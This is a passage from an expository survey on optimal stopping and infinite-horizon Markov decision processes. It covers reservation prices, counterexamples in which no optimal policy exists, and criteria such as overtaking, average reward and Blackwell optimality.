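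The limit condition holds, since her money ends at 0 and never stopping also brings 0. The peak condition fails because her expected highest sum is infinite. She wins exactly k rounds before losing with probability 0.4 × 0.6ᵏ, and her highest sum is then 2ᵏ. Each value of k therefore contributes 0.4 × 1.2ᵏ to the expected highest sum, and these contributions grow without limit.

A simple method for stopping problems is to look one step ahead, and stop when taking the current reward is at least as good as going one step further and then stopping. This works for the burglar. Once another burglary isn't worth the risk, it never will be again, because each further success only gives him more to lose. But in the doubling game, another round always looks worthwhile. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls looking one step ahead "the worst of all stopping rules" in problems where it always favours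 continuing but someone who never stops gets nothing.

So risk creates a best time to stop only if it eventually outweighs growth. If each round multiplies the prize by g and she keeps it with probability p, playing another round is better than stopping only if pg is greater than 1, however much she has. The donor whose fund grew and faced risk at constant rates was in the same position.

She could have a best place to stop if extra money mattered less to her as she got richer. Suppose w dollars are worth w/(w + 100) to her, so that no sum is worth more than 1. Both conditions of the theorem then hold. Another round is worth playing only if she has less than $25, so starting from $1 she should stop after five wins, with $32. But this changes what she wants, and if she values every dollar equally, she has no best plan.

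### What one more draw is worth

The house seller doesn't risk losing her prize, but pays to see each new offer. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies such searches through a character called Pandora, who has several closed boxes. She pays a fee for each box she opens, and when she stops she keeps the best reward she has found.

Suppose first that there are endlessly many boxes, all with the same cost c and the same chances of each reward. If the best reward so far is z, another box helps only if it contains more than z. Its expected gain is the average of X − z when the new reward X exceeds z, counting the gain as 0 otherwise. This expected gain shrinks as z rises. The *reservation price* is the value of z at which it equals the cost:

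E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

Pandora should open boxes until she finds a reward of at least z. If one more box isn't worth opening now, it won't be worth opening later, because the best reward she has found can't go down.

Suppose the rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the chance of a reward above x is e⁻ˣ. The expected gain over z is also e⁻ᶻ. If each box costs 0.01, we need e⁻ᶻ = 0.01, which gives z ≈ 4.6. Each box has a 1 per cent chance of containing at least that much, so the search takes 100 draws on average. On average, Pandora spends 1 unit and accepts a reward of about 5.6, which leaves her with 4.6. This equals z because, as Weitzman explains, the reservation price is also the expected value of the whole search when the supply of identical boxes is endless.

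The lowest reward Pandora should accept doesn't depend on what she has already spent, so she should still hold out for 4.6 after 500 disappointing boxes. Being able to go back to earlier rewards makes no difference either, as *Applications. Markov Models* shows for the house seller. An offer that wasn't good enough when she received it still isn't, because her prospects haven't changed.

Pandora behaves like a satisficer, since she takes the first reward that is good enough, but her threshold is set by comparing the value of another draw with its cost. A threshold of 4 would be too low, because she would stop when another draw was worth about 0.018 and cost 0.01. A threshold of 5 would be too high, because she would go on paying 0.01 for draws worth about 0.007.

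When the boxes differ, Weitzman gives each a reservation price calculated from that box alone. Pandora should open the box with the highest price first, and stop when her best reward so far exceeds the price of every box still closed. The order can be surprising, as in his example of a company that can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one year and saves 100 or 55 with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two years and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing.

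With interest at 10 per cent a year, the company should start with omega, because its reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56, even though developing only omega is worth 19.7 and developing only alpha is worth 55.5. The company can stop if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if it fails. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on his assumptions. For example, if opening one box also reveals something about the others, the best strategy can be very complicated.

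### When search becomes free

The reservation price rises as the cost c of a draw falls, but how far it can rise depends on the rewards. The table compares the exponential rewards with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the evenly spread rewards, *Applications. Markov Models* derives a reservation price of 1 − √(2c) when c is at most 1/2.

| Cost per draw | Exponential: price | Exponential: average draws | Even spread: price | Even spread: average draws |
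|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 0.553 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 0.859 | 7.1 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 0.986 | 71 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.9986 | 707 |

For exponential rewards, the price grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. If draws are free, another draw has a positive expected gain whatever Pandora has already found, so no price solves the equation. For evenly spread rewards, the price approaches 1. With free draws, she would have to hold out for exactly 1, which has probability zero, so she would never stop. She can still do almost as well as possible by accepting any reward above 0.999, but she has to choose that margin herself.

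A reservation price sets a threshold based on the cost of searching, so it can't set one when searching costs nothing. Someone naming a number of good days is in this position, because naming a larger number takes her no more time or effort.

Free search can still end if there is a best reward and each draw has some chance of finding it. *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (Vinci and Lidar, 2016) applies the house seller's rule to computer programs that search for good solutions partly at random. Each run has a cost, and the user stops when a solution meets the threshold. If the problem has finitely many possible solutions and the cost is low enough, the threshold lies between the best solution and the second best, so the user keeps running the program until it finds the best one.

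Weitzman shows that a reservation price exists as long as opening a box either costs something or delays the reward for someone who discounts the future. If exponential draws are free but each delays the reward by a period, and Pandora discounts by 1 per cent per period, her price is about 3.4 and she makes about 29 draws on average. Weitzman notes that we can also read the discount as a risk. Pandora's price is the same if she doesn't discount but each draw has a 1 per cent chance of ending the search and destroying everything she has found.

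### Costs that don't create a threshold

A loss at each step creates a best place to stop only if the gain from continuing eventually falls below that loss. Donald spends a day in Hell for every deal, but each deal earns him two more days in Heaven, however many he has already earned. Pandora's expected gain from opening another box shrinks as her best reward so far improves, so even a tiny fee per box eventually exceeds it.

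How quickly her gain shrinks depends on the chance of extremely large rewards. Suppose the average reward is still 1 and each draw still costs 0.01, but the chance of a reward above x is 1/(4x²) for x of at least 1/2. The reservation price is then 25 instead of 4.6, and the search takes 2,500 draws on average instead of 100. To set the right threshold, she therefore needs to know about rewards she will hardly ever see. Vinci and Lidar describe the same difficulty for their programs, where rare solutions can strongly affect the threshold but may not appear in a sample.

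These rewards have a finite average, but the average of their squares is infinite. This makes the expected highest payoff infinite even after subtracting the costs, so the peak condition fails. In *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, Ferguson and Klass (2010) show that some stopping rules then have both an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, so their expected value is undefined. Ferguson and Klass instead compare rules by their average result over many imagined repetitions of the whole search, and prove that no rule does better than the reservation price rule by this standard.

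Even that solution fails if the average reward is infinite. The expected gain from another draw is then infinite whatever Pandora has already found, so it exceeds any finite cost and she has no reservation price.

### Deadlines

If there is a fixed last step and expected rewards are finite, an optimal rule always exists, even when there is no penalty for waiting. *An unexpected connection between branching processes and optimal stopping* explains how to find it by *backward induction*, starting with the last step and working back.

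Suppose Pandora gets free draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, can't go back to earlier ones, and must take the last if she reaches it. The last draw is worth 0.5 on average, so at the second-to-last draw she should accept anything above 0.5. Her expected reward with two draws left is 0.625, so with three left she should accept only a draw above 0.625. Continuing in this way, she should hold out for at least 0.85 on the first of ten draws, and can expect about 0.86. With a hundred draws she can expect about 0.98.

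Even with a deadline, the best rule can be unattractive. If the doubling game lasts at most 100 rounds, the player who values every dollar equally should plan to play them all. Her expected winnings are about $83 million, but her chance of having anything at the end is about 1 in 15 billion trillion.

The deadline also has to come from outside, because if she may choose her own, a later one is always better.

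### Searching among options in a cycle

The theory of optimal stopping represents every reward by a real number, including the reward for never stopping. No numbers can represent the tenant's ranking of her three flats, so she can't calculate a reservation price. Once she has seen all three, she can't even identify the best one.

Suppose we apply the one-step comparison anyway. She would pay up to $20 to exchange any of the flats for one that beats it. Each viewing shows her A, B or C with equal chances, and she can keep the flat she already has. One of the three beats whichever flat she has, so another viewing has a one-third chance of a $20 improvement and seems to be worth about $6.67.

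If a viewing costs $10, she takes the first flat she sees, but if it costs $5, she never stops searching. At $5, she needs three viewings on average to find a flat she prefers to her current one, so each improvement costs her an average of $15, and she has spent about $45 by the time she returns to her first flat. The cost of viewing can settle whether she keeps searching, but it can't give her a reason to stop at one flat rather than another.

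A deadline does settle her choice. Suppose a landlord shows her the three flats once each, in an order she knows, and she can't go back. If she turns down the first flat, she will end up with the better of the other two. Because the three flats beat each other in a cycle, the first flat beats that one. She therefore takes whichever flat the landlord shows her first.

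## When does an infinite-horizon decision process have no optimal policy?

In a stopping problem, the agent only decides when to stop, but in a *Markov decision process* she has other choices too. At each step she is in some state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine her reward and the probability of each next state. The process has an *infinite horizon* if there is no last step. Researchers use these processes to model things such as gambling, queues and stock control.

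A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions. It may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may leave some choices to chance. The *value* of a policy from a given state is the expected total reward from starting there and following the policy. Many models *discount* later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value from any state, and *stationary* if its rule for choosing an action depends only on the current state.

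If there are finitely many states and actions and the discount factor is below 1, some stationary policy is optimal. For example, suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1 while it is young and 1.5 after a year, and then stops improving. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting a year to open a young bottle is worth 1.35, more than the 1 from opening it now. Waiting another year to open an old bottle is also worth 1.35, less than the 1.5 from opening it now. So the optimal policy is to keep young bottles and open old ones.

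*Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter, proves the general result with contracting mappings. The idea is to find values V that satisfy the *optimality equation*, in which γ is the discount factor:

V(state) = the maximum, over all actions, of (reward + γ × expected V of the next state).

We can start with any estimates of V, put them into the right-hand side, and use the results as new estimates. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, the estimates computed from them differ by at most γd. Repeating this shrinks the differences towards zero, so the estimates approach a single solution.

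There are finitely many actions, so in every state at least one achieves the maximum. If the agent always takes such an action, her first k rewards account for all of V except a remainder of at most γᵏ times the largest value. This remainder shrinks to zero as k grows, so her rewards total V. No policy can do better, because no action can bring more than the maximum.

### Stopping for 1 − 1/n

With infinitely many states, there may be no optimal policy. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives a simple example and credits it to Strauch. In state n, the agent can stop and receive 1 − 1/n, or go on to state n + 1 and receive nothing for that step, with no discounting. Ms C's game with the Devil has the same form if Heaven is worth 1 and Hell 0, since her chance of winning on day n equals the reward for stopping in state n + 1.

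As in her game, stopping later is always better, never stopping brings 0, and the supremum is 1. To show that no policy reaches it, let gₙ be the probability that she goes on if she gets to state n. Only one route leads there, so remembering how she arrived can't help her. If she starts in state 1, her chance of stopping in state n is

(1 − gₙ) × g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ₋₁.

These chances add up to at most 1, because she can stop only once. Her expected reward is the sum of these chances, each multiplied by 1 − 1/n. If all the chances are zero, she gets 0. Otherwise, at least one positive chance is multiplied by a number below 1, so the total is less than 1. The proof also covers an agent who uses a lottery to choose her stopping place in advance, since a lottery only gives her another set of chances.

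For example, if she stops with probability 1/2 in each state, her expected reward is about 0.31. Lowering that probability to 1/10 raises the expected reward to about 0.74, and lowering it to 1/100 raises it to about 0.95, but if she never stops, it is 0.

### When the best-looking action is always to go on

The usual way to find an optimal policy is to work out the supremum of the expected reward achievable from each state, then take the action that looks best by those values. Here the supremum is 1 in every state and stopping always yields less than 1, so the agent, like Ms C, always continues and gets nothing.

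Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, explains what is missing. Suppose that the rewards and losses under every policy have a finite expected total even when losses count as positive amounts. A policy is then optimal exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Conserving:** no action gives up any of the value that was still attainable.
- **Equalizing:** the expected value still attainable shrinks to zero as time passes, so that the agent doesn't leave any of it uncollected.

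Continuing forever is conserving, because a value of 1 always remains attainable, but for the same reason it isn't equalizing. Stopping in state n is equalizing but not conserving, because it gives up 1/n. In the finite discounted case, every policy is equalizing, because discounting shrinks the remaining value toward zero.

Ross shows that choosing the action that looks best in each state works when the agent wants to minimize costs that are never negative and has finitely many actions in each state. For example, if stopping in state n costs 1/n and continuing is free, she should continue forever, and choosing this way leads her to do so.

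For rewards that are never negative, Ross recommends the statistician David Blackwell's test, which uses the policy's own value instead of the supremum. A policy is optimal exactly when changing a single action and then returning to the policy would never improve on it. Going on forever fails this test because it is worth 0 and stopping would usually bring more.

But the test can fail when the payoffs are costs. Suppose someone can pay a $1 bill today or put it off for free, as often as she likes. If her policy is to pay at once, waiting a day and then paying also costs $1, so the test shows no improvement, even though never paying would cost her nothing.

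### Rewards that grow as fast as the discount

Discounting solves the stop-or-continue problem if the rewards stay the same. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent should stop in state 4, and the value of doing so is about 0.55 from state 1. In general, stopping in state n is at least as good as stopping in the next state once n² is at least 1/(1 − γ). With a factor of 0.99, states 10 and 11 tie for best, and with 0.9999, states 100 and 101 do. Each factor below 1 therefore has a best place to stop, but it moves further away as the factor approaches 1.

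However, discounting doesn't help if the rewards grow fast enough to cancel it. Hordijk and Tijms (1972), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, change the reward for stopping in state n to (1 − 1/n)/γⁿ. Someone who starts in state 1 reaches state n after n − 1 steps, so this reward is worth (1 − 1/n)/γ at the start. That value increases with n, so stopping one state later is again always better.

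| Stopping place | Reward there, with γ = 0.9 | Worth at the start |
|---|---|---|
| State 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| State 10 | 2.58 | 1.00 |
| State 100 | About 37,000 | 1.10 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The supremum is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the earlier proof shows that no policy, randomized or not, reaches it. Hordijk and Tijms point out that an older counterexample by Derman was weaker. It had no optimal stationary policy without randomization, but a randomized policy was optimal because its expected reward was infinite.

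### Too many actions

An optimal policy can also fail to exist when the agent makes only one decision, as when she names a number n and immediately receives 1 − 1/n. Discounting makes no difference in this case, but an optimal policy would exist if she could name only finitely many numbers, or if she also had an action worth 1, the limit of these rewards.

Over many steps, compactness and continuity may not guarantee an optimal policy. In an example of Hordijk's, an agent in state 1 chooses the probability a of moving to state 2, where she receives 1, and the probability b of moving to state 3, where she receives 2. Otherwise she stays in state 1. The process ends after either reward. She may choose any a and b whose sum is at most 1, as long as b is at most the square root of a.

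If she chooses the same a and b every time, she gets (a + 2b)/(a + b) on average. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, this is about 1.91, and with a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, it is about 1.99. Smaller chances bring her closer to 2 because b can then be larger relative to a. But she can rule out state 2 only by setting a to 0, which forces b to be 0 too, so she waits forever.

The set of actions is compact, and the immediate rewards and the chances of moving vary continuously, but the total reward over an infinite future is discontinuous. Discounting removes this discontinuity. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent does best with a at about 0.023 and b at about 0.15, which is worth about 1.77.

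Compact action sets and discounting together do not guarantee an optimal policy if rewards are unbounded. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) describes a process in which each action 1/n gives some chance of a payoff of n and otherwise a payoff of 1, while the limit action, 0, always gives 1. Suppose the chance of the larger payoff is 1/n. The expected payoff before discounting is then 2 − 1/n, which increases with n, but the limit action gives only 1, so no action is optimal. If the chance were 1/n² instead, the expected payoff would be highest at n = 2, where it is 1.25.

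### Getting within a margin

A policy is *near-optimal*, or ε-optimal, from a given state if its value there is within ε of the supremum. When the agent tries to maximize her chance of success, such a policy exists for every positive ε by the definition of a supremum, as *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) notes. The same is true of total rewards whenever the supremum is finite.

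In the stop-or-continue process, the agent can get within 0.01 of the supremum by stopping in state 100. But if she stops only there, she will never stop when she starts in state 101. Stopping in every state from 100 onwards fixes this. The policy is still stationary, and it is near-optimal from *every* state, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls uniformly near-optimal.

But she has to keep to one near-optimal policy. If she keeps switching to policies that stop later, she may never stop, like Vallentyne's satisficer.

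In some decision processes, no stationary policy comes within a small margin of the supremum of expected reward from every state. Blackwell showed this in 1967 for undiscounted, nonnegative rewards. Peerzada (2024) retells his example in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, a critique of Blackwell's paper of the same name. In state n, the agent can collect 2ⁿ − 1 dollars in instalments or toss a fair coin. Heads takes her to state n + 1, and tails ends the process with nothing. If she plans to toss k times and then collect, her expected winnings are 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ dollars, so the supremum is 2ⁿ.

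If a stationary policy collects in some state n, someone who starts there falls $1 short of the supremum, and if it never collects, she gets nothing. So no stationary policy is within 50 cents of the supremum from every state. But wherever she starts, someone who counts her steps can toss up to ten times and then collect, which leaves her less than a tenth of a cent short.

A stationary policy can still do very well in two other senses. Blackwell proved that if the starting state is random and the average supremum is finite, then for any chosen margin, some stationary policy comes within that margin of the supremum on average. In the example, the agent can do this by collecting only in states so high that she is unlikely to start there.

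She can also secure a large *share* of the supremum from every state. If she collects in state 10 and above, she gets at least 1,023/1,024 of the supremum wherever she starts, because a shortfall of $1 is a smaller share of a larger prize. Peerzada reports a general theorem by Donald Ornstein. Suppose there are countably many states (we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and the suprema are finite. Then for any chosen share below 100 per cent, some stationary policy secures that share from every state. If the suprema are also bounded, a small enough shortfall in share is a small shortfall in value, so the policy is uniformly near-optimal.

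With uncountably many states, even this can fail. Ornstein constructed a process in which the agent can make her chance of reaching a goal as close to 1 as she likes from every state, but every stationary policy gives her a chance below 1/2 from some state. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved that for any probability distribution over starting states, a stationary policy can secure any share below 100 per cent of the optimal value from all states except a set with probability zero.

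### When the agent needs to remember

Hordijk proves that if there are countably many states, expected totals are finite in the sense above, and some policy is optimal, then some stationary policy is optimal too. An example from Ross shows why the totals must be finite. An agent receives 1 each time she visits state 1. From any state n, she can climb to state n + 1 or try to return to state 1. The attempt to return fails with probability 1/(n + 1)², which ends the process, so returning is safer from higher states.

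If she always returns from state 9, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and she can expect 100 visits. Any other stationary policy also gives her a finite expected number of visits. But if she returns from state 1 the first time, state 2 the second time, and so on, she has a 50 per cent chance of never failing. Her expected reward is therefore infinite, but this policy requires her to remember how many times she has returned.

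Memory matters even more if her only goal is to keep returning for ever. Every stationary policy eventually fails with probability 1. But if she first returns from state 99 and climbs one state higher each time, she succeeds with probability 0.99. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019) reports that near-optimal policies for visiting a goal infinitely often can require infinite memory, whereas near-optimal policies for reaching a goal once need no memory when there are countably many states.

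### Which condition removes which defect?

| Condition | What it prevents | Where it fails on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions in each state | A single step with no best action | Stopping for 1 − 1/n |
| Compact actions, with continuous rewards and transitions | The same, when there are infinitely many actions | Hordijk's three states |
| Discounting | Always putting off a bounded reward | Rewards that grow as fast as the discount |
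| Bounded rewards | Growth that cancels the discount | Stopping for 1 − 1/n |

Hordijk and Tijms note that an optimal stationary policy exists, even with countably many states, if rewards are bounded, the discount factor is below 1 and each state has finitely many actions. The proof for finite processes still works because it needs the values to be bounded and each maximum to be achieved, but doesn't need the number of states to be finite.

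When there are infinitely many actions, compactness and continuity can still ensure that some action achieves the maximum. The transitions must be continuous too, meaning that a slight change of state or action only slightly changes what the agent can expect next. *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2014) gives general conditions of this kind under which a stationary policy is optimal for discounted costs.

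An agent often doesn't need a compact action set to have an optimal policy. *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2012) points out that many applications don't have compact action sets, and traces how mathematicians replaced this requirement with conditions on costs. For example, a shopkeeper may be free to order any quantity of stock, but if huge orders cost too much to be worth considering, she can limit her search to a bounded range.

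All these results depend on how the agent combines her rewards over time. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, construct a process with no optimal policy. It has three states and at most two actions in each. The steps come in pairs, and in each pair the agent takes a reward of 1 at either the odd step or the even step that follows. Her payoff is a weighted average of her rewards over all the steps, in which no single step has any weight.

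Half of the weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. The other half is on the even steps, and all of it falls on the multiples of 4, of 8, and of every higher power of 2. If she takes the even reward only at multiples of 1,024, she gets all of the second half and loses 1/512 of the first, so her payoff is 1 − 1/1,024. Taking it only at multiples of 2,048 would be better, but if she never takes it, her payoff falls to 1/2. With an ordinary long-run average, each of these policies would be worth 1/2, and she could choose any of them.

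## Which criteria can still choose among policies over an infinite future?

Whether a decision process has an optimal policy depends partly on how the agent combines her rewards over time. If she adds them up without discounting, a policy that earns 1 at every step has an infinite total, and so does a policy that earns 2. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that we can't compare policies by infinite totals.

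Discounting makes the totals finite if the rewards are bounded, but the agent may have no reason to care less about later rewards. This matters most when the rewards stand for the welfare of future generations. The economist Frank Ramsey called discounting their welfare "ethically indefensible" (quoted in Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018, *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*). Economists and mathematicians have therefore looked for ways to compare infinite futures without fixing a discount factor.

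### Two streams that take turns in leading

Suppose an agent will go round a loop of two states, X and Y, for ever. Leaving X earns nothing and leaving Y earns 2. At the start, she can either enter the loop at Y and receive nothing for that step, or enter at X and receive 1. Her choices bring these streams of rewards:

- A: 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
- B: 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

Stream B is a reward of 1 followed by stream A's rewards, each one step late. Both streams have infinite totals. Let S(T) be B's running total minus A's after T steps. S(T) alternates between 1 and −1, starting at 1, so B is ahead after odd-numbered steps and A is ahead after even-numbered ones.

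Let D(γ) be B's discounted total minus A's, with discount factor γ. Then

D(γ) = 1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

Most standard criteria count B as at least as good as A if some quantity calculated from S or D has a *lower limit* of at least 0. The lower limit is the lowest value that the quantity keeps coming arbitrarily close to as T grows or γ approaches 1.

| Criterion | Quantity | Result for B minus A |
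|---|---|---|
| Average reward | S(T)/T | Approaches 0 |
| Overtaking | S(T) | Alternates between 1 and −1 |
| Average overtaking | (S(1) + … + S(T))/T | Approaches 0 |
| 0-discount | D(γ) | Approaches 0 |
| 1-discount | D(γ)/(1 − γ) | Approaches 1/2 |

The last two belong to a family that Arthur Veinott introduced in the 1960s. For n = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, *n-discount optimality* uses D(γ)/(1 − γ)ⁿ. In finite processes, the case n = −1 is the same as average reward, and each higher n is at least as selective as the one before. *Blackwell optimality* requires D(γ) to be at least 0 for every γ close enough to 1. Under each of these criteria, a policy is optimal if its expected rewards are at least as good as every other policy's from every starting state.

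A and B tie under average reward, average overtaking and 0-discount optimality. Overtaking doesn't rank them, because each stream's total reward repeatedly falls behind the other's. Blackwell optimality ranks B higher, because B's discounted value exceeds A's by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is positive for every discount factor γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, the values are about 99.5025 for B and 99.4975 for A.

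The discounted totals show why some criteria miss this difference. A is worth 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 + γ), and B is worth 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 + γ). The first part grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and its size depends only on the long-run average reward, or *gain*, which is 1 for both streams. The second part approaches the *bias*, which measures how much a policy earns early on compared with its gain, and is −1/2 for both. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes the whole series of criteria, in which the agent compares policies by gain, then compares those with the highest gain by bias, and then continues with finer differences. A and B tie on gain and bias, and B wins on the next criterion.

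If B's first reward were 1.5 instead of 1, its lead would alternate between 1.5 and −0.5. Overtaking still couldn't rank the streams, but average overtaking would now rank B higher because its lead would average 0.5. Average reward would rank the streams equally even if B's first reward were a million. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, discusses a similar example and concludes that average reward makes too few distinctions and that overtaking is too strict.

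### What is guaranteed in a finite process

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every process with finitely many states and actions has a stationary Blackwell optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a short proof. There are finitely many stationary policies that don't randomize, and the discounted value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. Any two of these values are either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Above the largest of those values of γ, the order of the policies doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal there is optimal for every larger γ.

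For example, suppose one policy earns 10 immediately and then nothing, while another earns nothing at first and then 1 at every later step. The first is better if the discount factor γ is below 10/11, and the second is better if γ is above 10/11.

A Blackwell optimal policy is also optimal under the average-reward criterion and every n-discount criterion. In finite processes, average overtaking selects the same policies as 0-discount optimality, so an optimal policy always exists under average overtaking too.

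Overtaking doesn't rank every pair of streams, as A and B show. Neither overtakes the other, so both are maximal but neither is best. The agent has the same difficulty as Ashraf, who couldn't rank his two rescues. She could settle for a policy that no other policy overtakes, a weaker standard that economists studying growth have often used.

Even without the loop's regular rhythm, a process may have no overtaking optimal policy. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (1999) reports that Brown found such a process. One policy in Brown's example was still best among the stationary ones, even under a stricter version of overtaking that requires a policy's running total to be at least as high as its rival's at every step from some point on. If one policy's lead over another runs 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8 and so on, neither passes this stricter test against the other, although the lead shrinks to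 zero. The 1999 paper constructs another process in which no stationary policy passes the stricter test against all other stationary policies.

A Blackwell optimal policy can be hard to find even when we know one exists. One method is to solve the process for a single discount factor above the last important crossing, but that crossing can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites examples with N states in which 1/(1 − γ) must be of the order of 2 to the power N/3, so it doubles with every three extra states. Another method is to work through the n-discount criteria in order. Veinott showed that the agent can stop at n = N. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that if the rewards are whole numbers of limited size, she can stop at an n that grows only like the square root of N.

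The finer criteria matter only when the coarser ones tie. An agent who learns her rewards from noisy observations can detect a difference between two policies if she has enough data, but she can never confirm an exact tie. In Boone and Tuynman's example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is an unknown number near 0. If θ is exactly 0, the two tie in the long run and the first is better because it earns more early on, but if θ is even slightly positive, the second is better.

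Boone and Tuynman still construct a learning method whose chance of recommending a wrong policy shrinks to zero, whichever order of optimality the agent wants. But she may have no point at which she can stop and be, say, 95 per cent confident in her policy. They prove that a method can provide such a point only if exactly one policy passes the step-by-step optimality tests for both gain and bias. This condition is the same for average reward as for Blackwell optimality, so aiming only for the best average reward doesn't make it easier to know when to stop.

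### Is it reasonable to treat A and B as equal?

Jonsson asks which principles would lead someone to use average overtaking or 0-discount optimality. He starts with five:

- If one stream is never lower than another and is sometimes higher, it is better.
- Swapping two rewards within a stream makes no difference.
- If one stream is better than another whenever we cut both off after the same number of steps, from some number onwards, then the whole stream is at least as good.
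- Delaying two streams by a step, and putting the same reward before each, doesn't change how they compare.
- Adding the same stream to both doesn't change how they compare.

The overtaking criterion satisfies all five conditions, so they don't guarantee an optimal policy. But Jonsson proves that in a finite process, if a ranking satisfies the conditions, any policy that is optimal among stationary policies under that ranking is also average overtaking optimal among them.

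He then adds two principles, that the ranking must be complete for the streams that stationary policies produce and that it must be continuous. Continuity requires that if a stream becomes at least as good as another when any positive amount, however small, is added to its first reward, then it was already at least as good. A ranking that satisfies all seven principles must order these streams by average overtaking.

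Jonsson has a reason not to require completeness for all streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld report that a transitive ranking that satisfies the first two principles cannot be explicitly described if it ranks every pair of infinite streams. The finite processes avoid this problem because their stationary policies produce streams that eventually repeat, apart from a component that shrinks to zero.

A third theorem keeps the first and last of the original five principles and replaces the other three with one about compensation for delay. Under this new principle, delaying a stream by one step makes it neither better nor worse if the agent receives the stream's average reward in the meantime. The three principles together again imply the average overtaking ranking. A averages 1, and B is A delayed by one step with a reward of 1 in the meantime, so the new principle directly implies that A and B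 are equally good.

Jonsson and Voorneveld explain why the payment must equal the average. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A, the stream 0, 2, 0, 2, …, and a payment of c followed by A. By the principle about delaying both streams, she is also indifferent between one payment of c followed by A and two payments of c followed by A. So she is indifferent between c, c, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. These differ only in the first two steps, which total 2c in one stream and 2 in the other, so c = 1, the average of A.

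Someone who follows Blackwell optimality has to reject some of these principles. She prefers a single reward of 1 now to the same reward a step later, because the earlier reward's discounted value is higher by 1 − γ, so swapping rewards matters to her. She also violates continuity. She prefers B to A, but adding any positive amount to A's first reward would make her prefer A. Blackwell optimality therefore isn't neutral about time, because it uses a preference for earlier rewards to break ties, however little weight that preference has.

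### Turning an infinite future into one number

An agent could give each stream a value instead of comparing streams in pairs. Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, studies valuations of bounded streams under three conditions: a constant reward of 1 has value 1, the value of a sum of two streams is the sum of their values, and a stream whose running total is never behind another's is worth at least as much. He calls the last condition the *time value of money principle*.

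Neyman proves that every such valuation is a mixture of two kinds. An *impatient* valuation is a weighted average of the rewards, with weights that never increase over time. A *patient* valuation doesn't depend on the rewards in any finite number of steps, and lies between the lower and upper limits of the running average. Ordinary discounting, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, is impatient, and so is the average of the first million rewards.

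Every patient valuation gives both A and B the value 1, but impatient valuations can rank either one higher. Averaging the first million rewards puts A ahead by a millionth, while including the next reward puts B ahead by about the same amount. So B's advantage under Blackwell optimality depends on discounting at a constant rate, and an agent who cares about the distant future in another way need not prefer B.

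No valuation of Neyman's kind can respect overtaking. A reward slightly above 1 at a later step overtakes a reward of 1 at the first step, so every later step would need at least as much weight as the first. Since the weights add up to no more than 1 over infinitely many steps, the first step's weight would have to be zero. But then a reward of 1 at the first step would have the same value as a stream of zeros, which it overtakes.

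Every finite process has a policy that is optimal for all patient valuations at once, and any stationary Blackwell optimal policy is one. Flesch and colleagues derive this result from Neyman's work and ask whether it still holds without the time value of money principle. They combine rewards using an *aggregation charge*, which assigns a weight to every set of steps. The set of all steps has weight 1, each single step has weight zero, and the weight of two non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their weights.

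Under Neyman's principle, a set containing one step in 1,024 must have a weight of 1/1,024. The three-state process with no optimal policy relies on a charge that violates this principle by giving the multiples of 1,024 a weight of one half. Flesch and colleagues prove that the agent can't reach the supremum in that process even by randomizing.

Even when an optimal policy exists, the agent may need to remember her past actions to follow it if the charge violates the principle. In the same process, suppose the charge puts half its weight on steps 1, 5, 9, … and half on steps 4, 8, 12, …. Alternating between her two actions then earns her the full value of 1, but every stationary policy earns 1/2.

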